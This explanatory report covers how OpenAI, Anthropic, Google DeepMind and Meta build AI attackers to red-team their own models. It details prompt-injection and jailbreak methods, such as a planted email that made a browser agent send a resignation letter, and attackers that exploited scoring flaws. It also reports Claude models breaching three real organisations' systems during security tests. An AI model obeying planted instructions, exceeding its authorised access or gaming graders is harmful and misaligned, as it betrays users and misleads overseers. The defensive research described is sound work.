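# AI developers that build their own attackers: adoption, competition, release decisions and the risk of spread

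## What it means for a developer to build its own attacker

An internal attacker is an AI system that a developer builds or configures to find failures in its own models and safeguards, and keeps for its own use. At first, staff, contractors and invited experts did most of this work, trying to make a model misbehave before outsiders could. Developers now give part of it to AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published an account of its attacker, GPT-Red, in July 2026, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published an account of its own, Anvil, in November.

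OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example of what such a system finds. Atlas is a web browser in which an AI agent can read, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's attacker placed an email in a test user's inbox instructing the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instruction as genuine and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply. Atlas was already in public use. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks its attacker had found and released it to all Atlas users.

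### The basic terms

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its makers can fix the failure first. For example, someone who tries to get a children's AI maths tutor to talk only about football is red-teaming it. The model under attack, with or without its safeguards, is called the defender.

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to give help its rules forbid. For example, if a chatbot has been trained never to swear, a user might get it to swear by asking for a scene with an angry sailor. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on OpenAI's attacker, lists rewording, role-play and indirection among the usual forms. A universal jailbreak is an approach that works, with small changes, across many forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once.

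In a prompt injection, text makes a model follow instructions that its developer or user did not authorise. In a direct injection, the text is typed into the chat. For example, a shoe shop tells its chatbot to discuss only shoes, and a customer gets it to discuss something else by typing that the rule no longer applies. In an indirect injection, the text is in something the model reads while working, such as a recipe page with a line telling AI assistants to talk like a pirate. The victim is then the user who asked for a summary of the recipe, as the user of Atlas was. Wallace and colleagues treat both kinds as violations of a hierarchy in which the developer's instructions take priority over the user's and a web page has no authority.

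Agents make the problem larger. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that an agent takes in web pages, images, code and the output of other software, any of which can carry an attack. Its harmful actions are also harder to recognise, because each step can be harmless on its own. For example, saving a sensitive picture and sending an email may each be fine, but emailing that picture to the wrong person is not.

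Many developers add a second barrier around the model called a safety classifier, a separate AI filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations as they happen. A filter that blocks too much is useless, so developers track how often it refuses ordinary users. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an updated version of its filter raised refusals by 0.38%, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the later system and found no attack that got it to answer all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

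Researchers compare attackers by attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of ten scenarios and succeeds exactly once in five of them, its success rate is 5% of attempts but 50% of scenarios. The gap grows with the number of attempts per scenario. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so an attack that works 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty tries. OpenAI has used both measures for the same attacker. Wallace and colleagues count scenarios with at least one success, while a chart in the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), averages over all attempts. Neither rate is given for the resignation email, so it shows that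 the agent could fail in this way but not how often it would.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For example, a model rewarded for limericks that scan will learn to write them after enough rounds. Developers can train an attacker the same way, by rewarding it when the defender fails.

In adversarial training, the defender trains on attacks so that it learns to resist them. In the pirate case, it would see many doctored recipe pages and be rewarded for a plain summary of the recipe. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes a loop in which one model generates attacks, the developer trains a model on the results, and the process repeats. Wallace and colleagues observe that a model trained on a limited collection of attacks soon overfits to the patterns in that collection and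 stays vulnerable to an opponent who adapts. A developer that wants robust models therefore needs a source of new attacks.

### What an internal attacker is not

The terms "red team" and "AI hacker" cover several activities, and news coverage often confuses them. The headline of *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, calls Anvil a "red hacker", which suggests a program for breaking into computers. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page uses "red team" for a group that studies what AI systems can do and what that means for cybersecurity and national security, which is a wider job than getting past safeguards.

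Tests of hacking ability are the most common source of confusion about what counts as an internal attacker. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) explains that in these exercises the model receives a fictional scenario and looks for a piece of secret data on another machine, by any method it can find. A configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet. The exercises measured how well general models could break into networks and software, whereas an internal attacker targets another AI model or the filters around it.

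The distinction can be hard to see in practice. In one set of tests, Anvil tried to get a protected Claude model, the defender, to complete hacking exercises. The defender did the hacking, while Anvil attacked the safeguard that should have stopped the defender.

A human red team is not an internal attacker, even when it uses AI. OpenAI has brought in outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) distinguishes manual, automated and mixed methods. In a mixed exercise, an expert might devise an attack and have a language model write a thousand variations of it. An internal attacker takes a goal, tries something, reads the defender's response and works out the next attempt by itself. It also differs from the standard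 sets of test prompts that Anthropic and other developers run before a release, which stay the same however the defender responds.

### Early attackers and the problem of the single trick

The idea of using one language model to attack another dates from 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They wanted to supplement hand-written tests, which were expensive and therefore few. In their method, a language model wrote a question, the target model answered it, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and Gopher also wrote the questions. Prompted only with the start of a list of questions to ask someone, Gopher produced half a million, and the chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%).

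Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writer with reinforcement learning, giving it a higher reward when the classifier rated the reply as more offensive. This kind of training tends to make a model repeat one successful question, so they added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's output. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries. With a weaker one, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The training had reinforced questions about what someone would do if they were invisible, because these often drew offensive replies.

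A high success rate of this kind is of limited use because the developer finds the same weakness many thousands of times, and a defender trained on the results improves mainly on questions about invisibility. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same criticism of the 2022 method and calls the problem mode collapse.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI split the problem into two steps. First, a language model wrote a long and varied list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. One harmless goal was to make the defender mention winning a car. Then an attacker trained by reinforcement learning made several attempts in a row at each goal. From the second attempt on, its reward included a novelty term, equal to 1 minus the similarity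 between the new attack and the most similar earlier one. They measured similarity in style, after removing the part that came from the topic. Otherwise, an attacker could get a high novelty score by using the same trick on a different topic. They multiplied the novelty term by the terms for success and brevity, so an attack had to do fairly well on all of them to get a high reward.

The results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model, show the trade-off:

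| Attacker | Successful attempts | Diversity of style (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no attack training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Several attempts, with the style reward | 79% | 0.48 |

The 79% counts any attack that set off a general moderation filter. When Beutel and colleagues instead tested whether the attacker had achieved its assigned goal, the versions that made several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time. The attackers had largely ignored their goals and produced whatever set off the filter. Indirect prompt injection was judged only by the test for each goal, and the best version succeeded in 42% of attempts, compared with 2% for prompting alone. Results also varied considerably between training runs. Beutel and colleagues leave open the problem that an attacker can earn its reward by fooling the grader instead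 of the defender.

### The two designs in use now

The 2022 experiments already included small versions of both designs used today. One design prompts a model to attack, and the other changes the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) to make it attack better.

A trained attacker is the second kind, and GPT-Red is the best-documented case. To build one, a developer needs a strong model whose weights it can alter, many realistic scenarios, automatic judges, and defenders for the attacker to practise on. Each scenario has to specify what the attacker may change, such as one email or one search result, and what counts as a successful attack. The starting model must also lack the usual safety training, because otherwise it may refuse to attack anything, as Beutel and colleagues note. OpenAI let its Atlas attacker test each draft attack in a simulator, which returned a full record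 of the defender's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revised the draft before committing to it. Outsiders never see that reasoning, so the developer's attacker has an advantage over theirs. GPT-Red's training went further by using self-play, in which attacker and defenders train at the same time and each is rewarded for beating the other.

Building an attacker takes a lot of computing power up front. OpenAI says training GPT-Red took computing power on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product. The result is a set of weights specialised in attack, which OpenAI keeps separate from the models it releases.

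An agent attacker needs no attack training. It is a general model that is given tools and instructions and makes many attempts in parallel. According to 智东西, researchers can supply Anvil with some opening strategies, and it then starts many independent Claude sessions, each of which adjusts its next request to the defender's last reply. Each use takes many model requests; one series of tests took 649 sessions and about 132,000 requests. But the attacker tends to get stronger whenever the underlying Claude model does, without a new training run. The attacking model has to run without its own safeguards. When Anthropic left them on, they blocked up to 97% of the sessions, most of them at the first request. A developer can switch them off for internal use, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

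OpenAI's experiments give some idea of what each ingredient contributes. Wallace and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, a general model not trained for attack, for a single prompt injection per scenario, and it did about as well as human red-teamers. It did better with tools that let it query the defender and revise. GPT-Red, which was trained to work with such tools, succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 did with or without them. In a separate test with another untrained model, refining an attack step by step beat the same number of independent tries, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. So trying and revising helps even without training, and training adds a good deal more, at least for prompt injection and in OpenAI's own set-up. The experiments didn't test whether a trained attacker would beat Anvil at Anvil's work, much of which is getting dangerous requests past classifiers.

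## Which developers have built one and what they have disclosed

Google DeepMind and Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, use AI to attack their own models. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, published a detailed account of its attacks in May 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red. Meta, which makes the Muse models, described its own attacker in April 2026. The four companies have disclosed very different amounts.

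If a company reports that it runs an attacker against its own models, that is good evidence that it has one. A research paper is weaker evidence, because a company's researchers may publish an attack that its product teams never use. The phrase "automated evaluation" is weaker still, since it can mean a fixed list of prompts with software marking the answers. In November 2026, for example, the Indian newspaper Business Standard reported that Google DeepMind uses automated safety evaluations alongside manual red-teaming by specialist teams. Software also attacks Gemini, but a reader of that report could easily conclude that only people do.

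### Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* why Google DeepMind automated its attacks on Gemini. Its staff found the first successful indirect injections by hand, in a test environment, but manual testing could not keep up because Gemini's behaviour varied from run to run and new versions came quickly. For a sense of the pace, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists eleven cards the company issued or updated between February and August 2026.

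In the tests, Gemini acts as an assistant with access to email and a calendar. The conversation already contains something private, such as the user's passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if Gemini issues a working command that emails the private information to the attacker, but not if it only writes the command out as text.

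The attacker does not know the passport number or the earlier conversation, so the same injected text has to work on many different users. Shi and colleagues define the attacker's goal as finding the injected text x that maximises the expected value of A(M(u, d, x), d), where u is the user's request, d is the private data and M is Gemini's output. A is 1 if that output sends d to the attacker and 0 if it does not. Nobody can calculate this for all real users, so Shi and colleagues estimated it by creating 2,000 conversations with fictional users for each scenario. They developed injections on some of these conversations and tested them on others.

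They built four attacks:

- In Actor Critic, one language model proposes an injection, the defender returns the probability that it would comply, and another model suggests improvements.
- Beam Search adds random fragments to a plain request and keeps the ones that raise that probability.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, works only from the defender's written replies, as most outsiders would have to. It gives partial credit to replies that come close to the desired command.
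- Linear Generation rewrites injections that have already worked to fit new situations, and can produce many thousands of them.

All four search for better text without changing the attacking model's weights, so they are closer to an agent attacker than to a trained one.

Google DeepMind first ran the attacks on a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences against injection. In every scenario, at least one attack found an injection that worked in more than 70% of the test conversations, and TAP's success rate was close to 100% in nearly every scenario. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to develop. The public version of Gemini has further guardrails around the model, so these figures don't show how often an attack on a real user would have worked.

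Shi and colleagues then tried eight defences, such as paraphrasing the incoming email or asking a second model whether an attack had taken place. They tested each defence first with injections developed against the undefended model and then with injections developed against the defence itself. In 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence, the injections developed against the defence did at least as well as the earlier ones, and many defences that had looked good against the earlier injections looked worse against the new ones.

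### Training Gemini on the attacks

Google DeepMind also used the attacks to train Gemini 2.5. The researchers fed injections from the other three methods into Linear Generation, which used them to produce thousands of new ones. Each training example paired a successful injection with a reply in which Gemini ignored it and did what the user had asked. To get these replies, the researchers ran the model with a warning in its prompt not to expose private information, then filtered out any reply that still followed the injection. They fine-tuned Gemini on these pairs and also trained it adversarially with reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks through email but none through the calendar, so the researchers could use calendar attacks to test whether what Gemini had learned generalized.

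The table gives the share of test conversations in which each method's best injection succeeded.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues describe this as an average reduction of about 47%, meaning a fall of 47 percentage points, from an average of 89% to 42%. The results varied widely between attacks. Gemini 2.5 almost always resisted Beam Search, which relies on random-looking text, but TAP's fluent injections still worked nearly every time in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably made the improvement smaller. They had found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, presumably because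 they also follow the attacker's instructions better.

Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 are different model generations and differ in much more than this training, so the table can't show how much of the improvement the training caused.

Google DeepMind also ran a less demanding test, using 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded on 92% of the prompts with Gemini 2.0 and 18% with Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there.

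Combining the training with the warning gave the best result in the calendar scenario. TAP succeeded in 94.6% of conversations against Gemini 2.5, which had the new training, and in 6.2% when the warning was added to its prompt. Against Gemini 2.0 with the warning but without the new training, TAP succeeded in 10.8%. So in this scenario a short instruction helped far more than the training did. But a blanket warning could also stop the assistant from sharing private information when the user wants it to, for example when booking a flight.

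### What Google has said since

Google was running the attacks routinely by the time the paper came out. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), which accompanied the paper, describes an internal team that "constantly attacks Gemini". Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* reports that Google applies lessons from the attacks to current and future systems.

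By April 2026, Google was using such attacks to improve its filters as well as Gemini. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the process for Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs. Google collects new attacks from automated red-teaming, human red-teamers, outside researchers rewarded for reporting flaws, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is new and add it to a catalogue. A tool called Simula then generates variations on the catalogued attacks. Google uses the variations to retrain its filters, reword the instructions for its AI-based defences and harden Gemini itself. It tests new defences by attacking apps such as Gmail with and without them.

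Gavish reports that hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks but doesn't give the rate, so outsiders can't tell from the post whether Google has fixed the problem that TAP exposed in Gemini 2.5.

Google's model cards, which describe each model it releases, are less specific. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, lists safety results from automated evaluations and distinguishes these from human evaluation and red-teaming. The *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* card says that red-teaming, which could have been done by people, AI systems or both, helped improve the model. Gavish's post is better evidence than either card that Google was still using automated attackers in 2026.

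### Meta's attacker for Muse

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, describes an AI attacker that specialises in jailbreaks. It talks to the defender for up to five turns, so it can build up to a forbidden request gradually. Meta made it from a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training and gave it guidelines and strategies from experienced human red-teamers. Like Anvil, it is an agent attacker, because it makes many attempts in parallel and uses its failures to improve later ones.

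Meta used the AI attacker as the last stage of a test with 202 forbidden requests. Testers first made each request plainly. If the defender refused, they tried 23 publicly known attack templates, then a set of basic human strategies, and then more elaborate ones up to a page long. Only the requests that the defender still refused went to the AI attacker, because it needed the most computing power.

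By the end, at least one attack had worked for 44.6% of the requests to Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark had resisted the elaborate human-designed strategies better than Claude Opus 4.6, but it did worse once the AI attacker was added. If Meta had tested only human-designed attacks, it would have overestimated how well its model resists attack.

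The comparison between companies is only approximate. Meta chose requests that break its own content rules, and other developers may permit some of them. It also tested Muse Spark without any outside filters, while some rival models kept filters that Meta could not switch off. When Meta's staff reviewed answers that an AI judge had scored as clear successes for the attacker, they found that up to 30% were not. For example, an answer might sound forbidden but have nothing to do with the question. Meta added a second AI judge to catch these mistakes.

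The tests also showed that Meta AI, the assistant that runs on Muse Spark, was easier to jailbreak than the model by itself, despite having extra protection. Meta traced most of the difference to the product's instructions, which made the model more willing to comply with requests in general. Meta revised those instructions before launch, and the share of requests that could get through fell from 63% to 52%.

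It's less clear whether Meta trains Muse on what the attacker finds. Meta's report says the attacker helped generate examples that people could not feasibly find by hand. It also describes adversarial training with automated red-teaming as part of the company's robustness work. These statements make it likely that the attacker's jailbreaks reach the training data, but neither says so directly.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) found that jailbreak attacks worked for 25.2% of requests to the original Muse Spark and 0.5% of requests to version 1.1. In April, the figure for the original model was 44.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure also fell between the two reports, from 81.7% to 51.0%, so the test or its scoring probably changed. The fair comparison is between the two July figures for Muse Spark.

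Muse Spark 1.1 also did well in a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. Single attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time, compared with 6.1% against the original model. The test is useful independent evidence about the defender, but it doesn't measure how good Meta's own attacker is.

### Meta's research on trained attackers

Researchers at Meta's research laboratory FAIR and the University of Maryland have also trained an attacker, called RL-Hammer, and made the code public. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write prompt injections.

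At first, this failed against well-defended models because almost no attack succeeded, so the attacker received almost no rewards to learn from. Wen and colleagues got around this by training the attacker against a weak defender and a strong one together. RL-Hammer then succeeded in 98% of test cases against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5.

The attacker was not always effective against models it hadn't been trained against. The version trained against GPT-4o succeeded in 56% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 1% against GPT-5. Developers therefore can't assume that an attacker trained against another company's model will find the weaknesses in their own.

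RL-Hammer also tended to settle on one trick, much as Perez and colleagues' question-writing model had settled on questions about invisibility. When Wen and colleagues rewarded RL-Hammer for variety, it often changed capitalization or added irrelevant text, which raised its variety score without producing a new kind of attack.

Two other Meta papers describe training an attacker and a defender against each other. MART, from 2023, does this over several rounds. A paper from December 2025 treats the pair as players in a non-cooperative game, in which each pursues its own goal.

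These research papers show that Meta has people who know how to build a trained attacker, but not whether it uses one on its products, including Muse. RL-Hammer's targets included Meta's older Llama models and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the paper came out about six months before the Muse Spark report. Meta's summary of its training programme for Muse mentions "adaptive and automated red-teaming methods", which may or may not include RL-Hammer. Meta says the jailbreak attacker was inspired by a different method, published by Kritz and colleagues in 2025.

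### OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers

OpenAI has moved from research on automated attackers (Beutel and colleagues, 2024) to using one regularly on Atlas. It described the Atlas attacker in December 2025 and said the attacker could also imitate techniques seen in real attacks. According to Business Standard, OpenAI described in October 2026 how it tests the systems that monitor its AI agents, including against agents' attempts to evade or disable them.

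Anthropic disclosed less until late in the period. When it set up a Safeguards Research Team in 2025, it named automated red-teaming as one of the team's subjects but did not describe an attacker. Its account of Anvil in November 2026 was much more specific. That month it also recommended safety tests in which one AI model plays the user and responds to the tested model. Business Standard reported one example in which the user gradually presents a romance scam as an effort to help a widowed relative find a partner. A simulated user like this is close to an internal attacker, but it is meant to behave like a realistic person rather than to find the strongest possible attack.

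Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral may also have internal attackers, but their disclosures don't show whether they do. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi may have them too. A developer's silence would be weak evidence that it had no attacker. Meta, for example, keeps some details of its safeguards secret because it thinks publication would weaken them, and another company might keep quiet about an attacker for the same reason.

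### Timeline of disclosures

- **2024:** Anthropic describes automated red-teaming, and Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI publish their training method.
- **2025:** Anthropic sets up its Safeguards Research Team.
- **May 2025:** Google DeepMind describes its automated attacks on Gemini and the training of Gemini 2.5 on them.
- **October 2025:** Researchers at the University of Maryland and Meta publish RL-Hammer.
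- **December 2025:** OpenAI describes the attacker it uses on Atlas. Meta researchers publish their work on non-cooperative games.
- **April 2026:** Google explains how automated attacks help to protect Workspace. Meta describes its jailbreak attacker for Muse Spark.
- **July 2026:** Meta reports on Muse Spark 1.1, and OpenAI publishes its account of GPT-Red.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic publishes its account of Anvil.

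These dates show when companies disclosed their attackers, which may be long after they built them. Google DeepMind, for instance, trained Gemini 2.5 on its attacks before it published the paper.

### How far the practice has spread

| Developer | Trained or agent attacker | What it attacks | Whether attacks feed training | Whether it is released | Who checked the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
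| OpenAI (Atlas attacker and GPT-Red) | Trained | OpenAI's models and agents, especially by prompt injection | Yes | No | OpenAI's own researchers |
| Anthropic (Anvil) | Agent | Claude models and their safeguards | Main use is testing safeguards | No | Anthropic's own researchers |
| Google DeepMind (attacks on Gemini) | Closer to agent | Gemini, by indirect prompt injection | Yes, for both Gemini and its filters | Methods described in a paper | Google DeepMind's own researchers |
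| Meta (Muse attacker) | Agent | Muse Spark and Meta AI, by jailbreaks | Probably | Described in outline | Meta's own staff; outsiders tested Muse separately |
| Meta (RL-Hammer) | Trained | Llama models and other companies' models, by prompt injection | Research project | Code is public | The researchers who built it |

The practice has spread beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. All four developers use AI to attack their own models, and OpenAI and Google have both released models trained on the attacks. Only OpenAI has a documented trained attacker that it uses on its own products, while the others rely on general models, search methods or both. Any trend among these companies is towards automated attack in general rather than towards copying GPT-Red.

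Four companies are also too few to establish an industry-wide trend, especially since these four chose to publish. They differ in how much detail they give. Google's account of its 2025 attacks is thorough, but its 2026 post gives no success rates. Meta describes its attacker in a few pages of a long safety report.

In every row of the table, the main results come from the people who built the attacker. Business Standard notes that much safety testing still happens inside the companies that develop the models. This gives a developer a lot of influence over how safe its model appears. Google DeepMind could have reported only that old injections worked on Gemini 2.5 in 18% of cases, but its researchers chose to run a harder test and publish the 94.6% result.

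## How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-Red's predecessor, a narrower attacker built for the Atlas browser agent. Its attacks could take tens or hundreds of steps, because the browser agent had to come across the planted text, accept it as an instruction and carry it out across several pages. Earlier automated attackers mostly caused simpler failures, such as getting a model to output a particular phrase.

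OpenAI trained the Atlas attacker with reinforcement learning, but a reward that comes only at the end of a long attack doesn't show which step went wrong. The simulator's records of the agent's reasoning and actions helped the attacker identify that step. For example, they could show that the agent had opened the email but then stopped to check with the user.

OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies missing from both its human red-teaming and outside reports. When OpenAI retrained the agent, it prioritized the attacks that currently worked. The attack records also revealed weaknesses outside the model, so OpenAI could improve its monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards. OpenAI still expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

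### Why train the attacker at all

A simpler design keeps the attacker fixed and trains only the defender. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *IH-Challenge*. They gave the defender an easy rule from a high-priority source, such as including the word "kiwi" in every reply. The attacker, a model with no safety guardrails, then wrote a lower-priority message meant to make the defender break the rule. It could test and revise a limited number of drafts.

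The attacker did not learn during training, but its attacks got stronger because it revised its drafts against a defender that kept improving. The defender was a version of GPT-5-Mini, and its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

Guo and colleagues kept the rules easy to follow so that the attacker could win only by getting the defender to disobey. With a harder task, such as counting words, the attacker could have won by making the defender count thousands. The researchers also had short programs check the replies, since models in training often learn to exploit an AI judge's mistakes.

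Wallace and colleagues then used the same tasks to test whether it was worth training the attacker too. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test and revise its drafts, and one trained through self-play. The defenders that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The experiment used a smaller GPT-5 model and measured robustness only against direct prompt injections. The result supports the choice of self-play but can't show how much self-play added at GPT-Red's scale.

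### One round of training

GPT-Red's training repeated the same seven steps over and over. Here is how they would go in an invented round about a town library:

1. The training software picks an ordinary task, any files that go with it, and a defender. In this round, a user asks when the library opens on Saturday, and the defender searches the web.
2. The software picks a place where the attacker may write and gives the attacker a goal. Here, the attacker may edit the library's home page, and its goal is to get the word "pineapple" into the defender's answer. It can see the user's question and the original page, but it can't change the question or any trusted file, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent.
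3. The attacker writes a draft and tries it on the defender. The defender ignores the first draft. The attacker reads the record of what happened and writes a second draft, which works, so it submits that one. OpenAI discards the trial runs.
4. Computer programs and AI judges check that the attack follows the rules. It has to be in the right place, and sometimes it also has to fit a set format or length. An attack that breaks the rules earns zero, however well it would have worked.
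5. The software puts the submitted text into the home page and restarts the defender from the point where it reads the page.
6. The software works out a reward for each side. The attacker succeeds if the answer contains "pineapple". The defender succeeds if it ignores the attack and gives the right opening time.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models according to their rewards.

Suppose that each side can earn either 1 or 0. The possible results of the library round are then:

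| What happens | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The defender gives the right time and doesn't mention pineapple | 0 | 1 |
| The defender gives the right time and adds "pineapple" | 1 | 0 |
| The defender refuses to answer because the page looks suspicious | 0 | 0 |
| The attacker cheats by changing the user's question | 0 | No graded run |

The third row shows why the two rewards are not simply opposites. If the defender earned a point whenever the attack failed, it could score well by refusing every task that involved a web page, which would make it hard to attack but useless. OpenAI avoids this by rewarding the defender only when it finishes the user's task.

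The restart in step 5 means that, over many rounds, the attacker earns more from attacks that work reliably than from those that succeed by chance. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a draft that worked once in a trial may fail in the attempt that counts.

Other scenarios use different rewards. In direct prompt injections, a program can usually check whether the defender broke a rule, so one side's win is often the other's loss. In jailbreaks, an AI judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker is rewarded for raising that score and the defender for lowering it. Wallace and colleagues reject jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation, because the answer would give the user no new information.

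The checks are not perfect. In one direct-injection scenario, the defender had been told not to use emojis or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. So some of the attacker's wins in training came from flaws in the scoring, the problem Beutel and colleagues had left open in 2024.

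In smaller self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker started with simple attacks, such as telling the defender to ignore its earlier instructions, and later developed more elaborate ones. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender, including the early ones, which suggests that the attacker kept its old skills as it learned new ones.

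### The main design choices

OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. A strong general model has already learned what a normal email or code file looks like and can plan over many steps. OpenAI had given a similar reason for building the Atlas attacker from its frontier models, saying that the attacker improves as the underlying models do.

GPT-Red's training was on the scale of a large post-training run, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. They don't give the computing power in hours or dollars, so outsiders can't work out what a copy would cost. The researchers told MIT Technology Review, for its article *Meet GPT-Red*, that they had worked on the model for more than a year.

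A run of that size needs a huge number of scenarios, which OpenAI made by converting ordinary tasks it already used to train its models. A task about answering email becomes an attack scenario when the attacker is allowed to rewrite the body of one message. OpenAI also converted tasks involving web research, calendars, coding projects and the software functions that outside developers connect to its models. In scenarios that use pictures, the attacker might replace a scanned document with an altered copy, which must still show the facts the defender needs for the user's task.

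This approach has two advantages. The scenarios resemble the work that OpenAI's models will do, and their range grows whenever OpenAI trains its models on a new kind of work. But the attacker practises only the attacks that the scenario allows. In the prompt injection scenarios, it can change one tool's output or a small set of unprotected files. A real attacker who could plant text in several places at once would have more options.

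OpenAI also trained GPT-Red against many defenders. In early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, as the 2022 attackers had settled on questions about invisibility. When there were many defenders with different strengths, no single trick worked on all of them, so the attacker had to look for each one's weakness. Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an attacker against nine fixed models, then trying the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many of the attacks didn't transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular models.

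OpenAI's researchers also tried training only the attacker while keeping the defenders fixed. The resulting attackers did well against the model they had trained against, did worse against other models, and were more likely to repeat themselves. The evidence that GPT-Red's own attacks are varied is weaker, since it comes mainly from the researchers reading through them.

OpenAI's last choice was to mix in some of its standard training for honesty, following instructions and interactive coding. A model trained only to attack could get worse at these, and OpenAI needs them in an attacker. Its researchers must be able to give GPT-Red a goal and limits and expect it to keep to both. Wallace and colleagues found that they could steer it well with a few examples or general advice about strategy.

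The goals are separate from the rest of the scenario, so OpenAI can add new ones. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI added self-copying prompt injections to the goals after finding some in training simulations, though it had found none in real incidents.

GPT-Red was the last in a series of attackers. OpenAI had used weaker versions in training its models since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to the company's announcement of their work. Once GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

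### The contest with human red-teamers

In OpenAI's best-known test of GPT-Red, a rerun of a public contest, GPT-Red and human red-teamers attacked GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

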